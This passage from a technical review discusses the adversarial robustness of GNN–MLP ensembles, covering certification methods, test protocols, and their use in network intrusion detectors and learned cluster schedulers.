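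Mafi and colleagues also used the formula for adversarial training, which recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy on Cora and Citeseer. Similar training might make the ensemble's MLP more robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues found few defences against changed features. GCN-SVD also filters the feature matrix, but in preliminary tests it was hardly more robust than an undefended GCN, even against attacks that ignored the filter.

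### Guarantees for individual nodes

An attack can prove that a prediction is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe against a stated set of changes requires a certificate. If β-GNN averages probabilities, the margin bound provides one with almost no extra computation, but only for nodes on which the MLP is confident enough.

Exact verification can cover more nodes by checking the GNN too. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) describes a tool for this called Roblight. The user specifies which edges an attacker could change, how many in total and, optionally, how many at each node. Roblight then determines whether any allowed set of changes would alter the prediction for a given node.

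Checking every allowed graph would take too long. If an attacker may add any two edges to one Cora paper, there are about 3 million possible graphs. Roblight treats the edges that could change as unknown and runs a fast test with three possible results: an attack exists, no attack exists, or the test is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, Roblight picks one unknown edge and tests the graphs with that edge and the graphs without it separately. It repeats this until it has an answer.

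In the averaging example, one fast calculation can rule out many attacks at once. A node and its four neighbours all score +1, and no other node scores below −1. If the attacker may add three edges, the node's score can't fall below (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25, whichever nodes they choose, so the prediction is safe.

The fast test won't always settle the question, and in the worst case verification time doubles with every unknown edge. The problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every graph is unlikely to exist. According to Lu, Tan and Benedikt, exact verification works only for very small GNNs, for example those with three layers. β-GNN's backbones often have only two layers. However, Roblight would need changes to verify a GCN, because it handles GNNs that take a sum, mean or maximum over neighbours, whereas a GCN takes a weighted sum.

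A certificate for the GNN can also apply to the ensemble. If no allowed change alters the GNN's prediction and the MLP predicts the same class, the ensemble must predict that class too. The ensemble's certified nodes would then include both the nodes that satisfy the margin bound and the nodes where the GNN's certified prediction matches the MLP's.

Randomised smoothing is less precise but works with any model. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and predicts the class with the most votes. Suppose each copy keeps each edge with 20% probability, and the true class wins 75% of the votes. If an attacker adds one edge, 80% of the copies won't contain it, and the vote among those copies is unchanged. The true class then gets at least 0.8 × 75% = 60% of the votes. With two added edges, the guaranteed share is only 48%, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

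The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of copies. The model also has to classify nodes with most of their edges missing, which can lower clean accuracy. An ensemble might cope better than a GNN alone, since its MLP doesn't use the edges.

None of these certificates bounds the damage an attacker can do by poisoning the graph before training. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences had no method for computing them.

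### How to test a GNN–MLP ensemble

A convincing test would combine the strengths of both studies:

1. Use at least five data splits and train each model several times on each. Choose the settings on the validation nodes of the clean graph, and create new attacks for every split. Ten training runs on the same attacked graph don't show how much the results depend on that graph.
2. Compare the ensemble with its backbone alone, an MLP trained alone and an equal average of the two. Give every rival defence the same backbone where possible. Under changed edges, an ensemble that does worse than the MLP has failed.
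3. For evasion, measure clean and adversarial accuracy with the same trained model on the same nodes. Include nodes that it misclassified before the attack, so that a model can't gain by ignoring useful edges. For poisoning, retrain with the same settings.
4. Start with the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published. If any of them removes the ensemble's advantage, no new attack is necessary. Passing this test proves little, since GCN-SVD would have partly passed it without the graphs made specifically for it.
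5. Attack the whole ensemble. For evasion, use PGD on its margin and the greedy search for single targets. For poisoning, use Meta-PGD with β and the MLP included in the training calculation. Report the result of the strongest attack at each budget.
6. Include targets with few and many edges, and test both fixed budgets and budgets proportional to degree.
7. Test changed features separately. The MLP is no longer a safe baseline here, so Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores features.
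8. Report the share of test nodes that the ensemble classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

The certificates give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the attacks give an upper bound. For example, if 45% of the test nodes are correctly classified and certified for a given budget of edge changes, and the strongest evasion attack with that budget leaves accuracy at 68%, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 45% and 68%. Better certificates or stronger attacks can narrow this range.

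## Would the ensemble protect an anomaly detector or a scheduler?

The ensemble might protect an intrusion detector against an intruder who only adds connections, but probably not against one who also disguises the traffic. It suits a scheduler poorly, because the dependencies between tasks determine what can run next, and the MLP, which ignores them, can pick the wrong task even when the graph is correct. The evidence for both answers is indirect, because Aslan and colleagues motivated β-GNN with computing systems but tested it only on citation and Wikipedia graphs, and the later tests by Ai and colleagues also used citation graphs.

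### What a flow's own features reveal

Aslan and colleagues compare graphs of network traffic and hardware faults to Chameleon and Squirrel, because edges in all of them often join nodes of different classes. Adding an MLP helped little on Chameleon and Squirrel, where the MLP itself was weak, and helped most on Pubmed, where the MLP did well. For an intrusion detector, the benefit therefore depends largely on what a model can learn from a flow's own features, such as its duration and byte count.

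Wasswa, Abbass and Lynar (2025), in *Are GNNs Worth the Effort for IoT Botnet Detection?*, compared an MLP with two GNNs, a GAT and a GCN, on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine internet-connected devices and two families of botnet software. They compressed each record's 115 features to eight numbers and trained all three models on these. Every model was more than 99.93% accurate at separating attacks from normal traffic. With ten classes of traffic, the MLP's accuracy was 99.72%, the GAT's 89.46% and the GCN's 86.42%.

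The GNNs probably did worse because of how Wasswa and colleagues built the graph. They connected each record to the three records whose eight numbers were most similar to its own, so the edges held no information that the MLP lacked, and averaging over neighbours may have blurred the differences between similar attacks. A graph of which machines contacted each other could still help, but they didn't test one.

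N-BaIoT also seems to be an easy dataset. Wasswa and colleagues split it at random, so very similar records from one attack can appear in both the training and test sets. Only about a fifth of the records are normal traffic, whereas attacks are rare on most real networks. Even 99.93% accuracy means about 350 errors on the roughly 496,000 test records. If all of them were false alarms, the detector would flag 0.34% of normal records.

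Galli and colleagues cite earlier work in which GNNs beat detectors that look at each flow separately, but they didn't test such a detector themselves on CTU-13 or ToN-IoT, so we can't tell from their results how much an MLP would add to E-GraphSAGE. An ensemble is worth building only if each model catches attacks that the other misses. For example, every flow in a network scan may look ordinary, even though it is unusual for one machine to contact hundreds of others.

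### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 flows are malicious. The table compares a detector that never raises an alarm with a GNN that wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. In the last row, an intruder has added connections to hide most of the malicious flows.

| Detector | Malicious flows found | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
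| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | no alarms |
| GNN, no attack | 90 | 99 | 98.9% | 48% |
| GNN, under attack | 10 | 99 | 98.1% | 9% |

The useless detector has the highest accuracy, and an attack that hides 80 malicious flows lowers the GNN's accuracy by only 0.8 points. The detection rate (recall) and precision (the share of alarms that are real) are more informative than accuracy.

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Galli and colleagues kept ten benign flows for every malicious one. Without an attack on the graph, their ordinary detector for the Menti botnet found all 565 malicious test flows with a precision of 99.3%, which implies four false alarms among 5,650 benign flows. If only one flow in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector would raise about 700 false alarms for every 100 correct ones, and its precision would be 12%.

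The F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, can also stay the same when false alarms increase, which matters to analysts. For the Virut botnet, adversarial training left the F1 score at 0.945, but the detection rate rose from 91.3% to 94.4% and precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. As a result, the share of benign flows that the detector flagged rose from about 0.20% to 0.53%.

The loss that sets β has a similar problem, because benign flows dominate it. Suppose a poisoned GNN gives the true label a probability of 0.995 on 9,900 benign flows and 0.1 on 100 malicious ones, while the MLP gives it 0.98 and 0.7. With both models held fixed, training settles at a β of about 0.5, because the GNN's slightly higher confidence on so many benign flows outweighs its errors on the malicious ones. The ensemble then gives each malicious flow a 0.4 probability of being malicious. With an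 alarm threshold of 0.5, it misses all 100, although the MLP alone would catch them all.

### Choosing β for a fixed number of false alarms

A lower threshold would fix that example, since the benign flows get a score of only about 0.01. On real traffic, benign scores vary, and a lower threshold means more false alarms. It therefore makes sense to choose β and the threshold together, starting from the number of false alarms that analysts can check. If a network produces a million flows a day and the analysts have time for 100 false alarms, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.01%. The operator could then proceed as follows:

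1. Set aside labelled traffic, including known intrusions, from a later period than the training data.
2. For each β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, average the two models' probabilities and set the threshold so that 0.01% of the benign flows exceed it.
3. Measure the detection rate at that threshold, first on the recorded traffic and then with extra flows from the compromised machines.
4. Choose the β with the best average, given how often intruders are likely to add such flows.

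The table uses invented detection rates to show how the choice can change.

| β | No added flows | With added flows | Average if 5% of intruders add flows | Average if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MLP alone) | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 68% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 1 (GNN alone) | 94% | 5% | 89.6% | 76.2% |

The GNN alone is best if few intruders hide by adding flows, but β = 0.3 is best if one in five does. An intruder who knows about the detector would presumably always add flows, which favours a low β.

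This procedure needs a lot of benign traffic. A single false alarm in the Menti test set is 0.018% of the benign flows, so the set is too small to choose a threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.01%. A million benign flows would give about 100 false alarms at that rate, enough for a fairly stable threshold.

The ensemble also needs labels, which many detectors do without. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes GraphIDS and Anomal-E, which reduce the need for labels by learning to reconstruct edge features or to tell a real graph from a corrupted one. Such a detector has no labelled loss for learning β, so the operator would still have to collect some confirmed attacks.

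A low threshold makes the MLP's protection stronger. Let *g* and *m* be the probabilities that the GNN and the MLP give to a flow being malicious, and let *t* be the threshold. The worst that added edges can do is push *g* to 0, so the ensemble still raises an alarm if

$$(1-\beta)\,m > t.$$

With *t* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this protects every malicious flow that the MLP scores above 0.2. With *t* = 0.5 and the same β, the MLP couldn't protect any flow. But the lower threshold also lets the GNN cause an alarm by itself whenever β is greater than *t*. An intruder who can make the GNN give harmless flows high scores could overwhelm the analysts with false alarms.

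Analysts also need to notice an intrusion, not every flow in it. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of catching each flow, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. But flows from one intrusion often resemble each other, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. Counting detected intrusions as well as detected flows would show whether this happens.

### Intruders also control their features

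The inequality assumes that the intruder does not change *m*. But an intruder can change the MLP's input by padding a transfer with extra bytes, slowing it down or splitting it into several flows. In experiments by Venturi and colleagues on CTU-13, large changes of this kind hid most malicious flows from a random forest but few from the GNNs. The GNNs failed when the intruder added benign flows instead.

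An intruder who controls a machine can attack the edges and the features at once. If the GNN then gives a malicious flow a score of 0.1 and the MLP gives it 0.2, their weighted average lies between 0.1 and 0.2 whatever β is. Aslan and colleagues expect β to fall when someone attacks the edges and to rise when someone attacks the features, but it can't do both at once, and it doesn't change after training.

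The intruder does face some limits. Galli and colleagues assume that an outsider doesn't know which features the detector uses and can't observe its predictions. The intruder's goal also limits some features, since stealing a gigabyte of data means sending at least that much, although perhaps over many flows. It may help to train the MLP on copies of malicious flows with added duration and bytes, because an intruder can easily increase both.

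### A scheduler that ignores dependencies

A scheduler chooses which job to run next, and the right choice often depends on which jobs need which results. Suppose a cluster has one ordinary machine and one with a graphics card. Job A takes three hours and job B takes two, both on the ordinary machine. Job C takes six hours on the machine with the graphics card and needs the output of either A or B. The table shows when all three jobs are finished.

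| First job on the ordinary machine | If C needs A's output | If C needs B's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| B | 11 hours | 8 hours |

The features of the three jobs are the same in both columns. An MLP that receives only those features must make the same choice each time, so it is wrong in one of the two cases, however well it was trained. "Shortest job first" always starts with B, so it is also wrong in one case. The critical-path rule makes the best choice in both. It adds the durations along the longest chain that starts with each job. If C needs A's output, the sums are nine hours for A and two for B, so the rule starts with A.

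One could give the MLP more informative features. *PPO-STGNN* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by its depth in the graph, its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, and a critical-path score. With that score, an MLP could rank A and B correctly. But the score is computed from the edges, so an attacker who changes the edges also changes the MLP's input, and the attack then affects both halves of the ensemble.

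Changed edges would affect the schedule even if the MLP didn't use them. In Decima (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, 2018), the network chooses only among stages (task groups) whose predecessors have finished, according to the dependency graph. Suppose C needs only A's output, but someone adds a false dependency on B. C then can't start until both have finished, and the work takes 11 hours whether A or B runs first, so even a perfect MLP with all of the weight couldn't save any time.

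The margin bound is also less useful for a scheduler. If the list of runnable tasks stays the same, a confident MLP can guarantee that changed edges won't alter the choice, but not that the choice is good. Fitting β would also be difficult, because a scheduler has no true labels. Decima learns from the number of unfinished jobs over time, which depends heavily on which jobs arrive next.

### Learned schedulers without the graph

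Mao and colleagues trained a version of Decima that scored each stage from its raw features, without the GNN. In a simulation with 1,000 arriving jobs, this version soon became unstable as the load increased. At high load it did worse than a simple rule for sharing the cluster between jobs.

Mao and colleagues attribute Decima's failure without its GNN to the loss of the GNN's summaries of the work remaining in each job and the load on the whole cluster. An MLP could receive both totals as ordinary features, since adding up the remaining work doesn't require edges. The version without the GNN also still had information about which stages could run, so the missing edges may not be the main reason it failed.

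Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cloud Workflow Scheduling Based on Graph Attention-Driven Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that many other schedulers also use the dependencies mainly to determine which tasks can run. Their scheduler feeds the dependencies into a GAT as well, so that it can distinguish tasks with similar features but different positions in a workflow.

On validation jobs, Qi and colleagues' MLP scheduler took about 110 seconds and their GNN scheduler took less than 60. The GNN scheduler also tracked how the load on each machine changed over time, so the dependencies explain only part of the difference. In a separate comparison with fixed rules, the GNN scheduler took 124.8 seconds, only 4% less than the 130.5 seconds a greedy rule took. Qi and colleagues don't explain why their GNN scheduler took twice as long there as on the validation jobs, so neither figure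 is strong evidence.

### Falling back on a fixed rule

An operator could switch to a fixed rule when the learned scheduler does badly, instead of averaging it with an MLP. The best simple rule in the Decima experiments gives each job a share of the cluster proportional to *T*^α, where *T* is the job's total work. The best α was usually about −1, so a job with twice the work gets half the share. This rule needs no information about the dependencies beyond the list of runnable stages.

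Mao and colleagues compared it with versions of Decima trained at different job arrival rates. In the test, a job arrived every 45 seconds on average.

| Scheduler | Average job completion time |
|---|---|
| Tuned sharing rule | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained with a job every 45 s | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained with a job every 75 s | 104.8 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture of rates | 82.3 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture and told the current rate | 76.6 s |

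Always using the rule would make jobs take 39% longer than with a well-matched Decima. But when Decima had trained on the wrong arrival rate, the rule was 13% faster. The standard deviations were large, at 24 to 38 seconds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

A scheduler is easier to monitor than an intrusion detector because its failures soon become visible. If the queue keeps growing or jobs take much longer than similar ones did last week, the operator can switch to the scheduling rule without knowing whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a change in demand. An intrusion detector that misses an attack produces no such signal. Neither the rule nor an MLP can repair false dependencies, but the rule's behaviour is easier to predict.

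A fixed rule can produce a poor schedule even when the graph is correct. Mao and colleagues describe a job with two branches that the critical-path rule finishes in about 28 time units, although the best schedule takes about 20. A more cautious way to use learning is to keep the existing scheduler and adjust only its settings. *Learning to Score* (2026) does this by tuning the weights of the functions a scheduler uses to score its options, partly because giving a learned agent full control raises safety concerns.

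### Drift and retraining

Graphs in computing systems change constantly, even without an attack. E-GraphSAGE can handle machines that weren't in its training data, so a new laptop doesn't require retraining. The effect of larger changes is harder to predict. *MoSAIC* (2026) reports that a learned scheduler did only moderately worse on kinds of task graph that it hadn't trained on, whereas Hattay and colleagues found that some of their learned schedulers failed. *RLScheduler* (2019) reports that a learned scheduler did worse on records from other clusters but no worse than a badly chosen rule, which is a weak guarantee for an operator who already has a good one.

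Regular retraining keeps a model up to date but gives an intruder a chance to poison it. Galli and colleagues assume that the labels for malicious traffic come from alerts that analysts have confirmed. If the operator treats all other traffic as benign, any attack that the detector misses enters the next training set with the wrong label. Suppose 100 similar malicious flows occur every month and the detector misses 60. A model retrained on that month's data learns to give such flows a 0.4 probability of being malicious, and with a threshold of 0.5 it misses all 100 the next month. The MLP trains on the same labels, so ignoring the edges doesn't protect it.

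Updating the threshold carries a similar risk. If the operator allows 100 false alarms a day, an intruder could send 200 strange but harmless flows a day. The operator would have to raise the threshold above the scores of at least 100 of them, which might let some real attacks go undetected. Before each update, the operator should test the new model and threshold on a fixed set of attacks that analysts have checked by hand, and keep the old version if it detects more of them.

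β can also move for harmless reasons when the ensemble retrains, which limits its use as an alarm. A new backup server that contacts every machine each night makes the edges less informative, so β may fall. A software update that changes the usual length of flows makes the MLP less accurate, so β may rise, and the ensemble then becomes more vulnerable to added edges. β also falls if the GNN stays the same and the MLP improves. To find out what has changed, the operator can measure each model's detection rate separately on recent, verified traffic. An upper limit on β would keep a routine update from weakening the MLP's protection.
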